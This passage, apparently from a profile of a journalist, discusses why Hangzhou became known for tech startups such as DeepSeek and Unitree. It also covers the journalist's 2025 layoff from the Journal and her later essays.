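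Fortune (2025) quoted the analyst Grace Shao, founder of the AI consultancy Proem, who put more weight on geography. She said that Hangzhou was far enough from Beijing to escape its bureaucracy and close enough to Shanghai to draw on international money and talent. Her explanation is compatible with Lu's emphasis on government money, since a city can benefit from both generous local officials and distance from the central ones. Shao also named Alibaba and NetEase as sources of talent, a point on which Lu and the Times agree. The Times also mentioned low rents.

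Hangzhou's advantages are not unique, since Beijing also has large technology companies, leading universities and a government that spends heavily on AI. They better explain why Hangzhou was ready for an AI boom than why it drew so much of the attention. Luck may be part of the reason, because a single company, DeepSeek, did so much to make the city famous.

ChinaTalk's *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree* objects to the trend of calling the city China's Silicon Valley, because the comparison misleadingly suggests a secret base built to challenge the United States. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but if the city's planners took Silicon Valley as their model, as the Journal reported, the comparison is partly Hangzhou's own. The word "AI" needs more care, because the celebrated startups also include Unitree, which makes robots, Game Science, which made the hit game Black Myth: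 Wukong, a developer of brain-machine interfaces, and a platform for spatial design. Hangzhou was producing several kinds of successful technology companies, and foreign readers in 2025 were most interested in the AI ones.

Government support has also frightened off foreign venture capital firms, several founders told the Times. They said founders could either take government funds and make products for the Chinese market, or raise enough money on their own to open an office somewhere like Singapore and court foreign investors. For most, only the first was realistic. Lu's 2020 article for The Wire China described the same suspicion of Zhang Shoucheng's venture fund, which attracted the attention of American officials because it had money from a Beijing development company.

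The founders in Hangzhou also faced the question about chip supply that Baidu's investors had asked in 2022. Many Chinese companies had stockpiled Nvidia chips despite the American restrictions, and Chinese-made chips were good enough to run some AI services. In mid-2025, nobody knew how long the stockpiles would last or how soon Chinese chipmakers would catch up.

### After the Journal

On September 5, 2025, Roush reported on the business journalism site Talking Biz News that the Journal had laid off several people, including Lu. He gave no reason and did not say how many others had lost their jobs. The Hangzhou story appeared the same month. Lu now describes herself on her Bluesky profile as "ex WSJ, Protocol, CNN."

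Roush also listed Lu's awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia, the Asian American Journalists Association, and the two societies that had honored her student work in 2015 and 2018. Her 2026 biography at ChinaFile adds the Overseas Press Club of America and Asia Society, but that list combines fellowships and awards. Asia Society publishes ChinaFile, so the mention of Asia Society may refer to her earlier fellowship there. Neither list gives categories or years, so it is unclear whether any of the awards were for her reporting at the Journal.

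After the layoff, Lu wrote a personal essay, "My Grandmother's Hens," which ChinaFile published on June 11, 2026. She had visited home that January, and her grandmother had cooked for her, as she always did to show affection. Lu writes that she did not fully understand how much work it took to make eight dishes at once until she began hosting a monthly supper club in New York. The essay appeared in ChinaFile's Postcard series, which also ran her 2019 piece on Chinese feminists abroad. In "Scallion Dutch Baby," a June 2020 essay in the same series, she described eating four-cheese pizza with cauliflower in soy sauce and vinegar while her birth country and her host country blamed each other.
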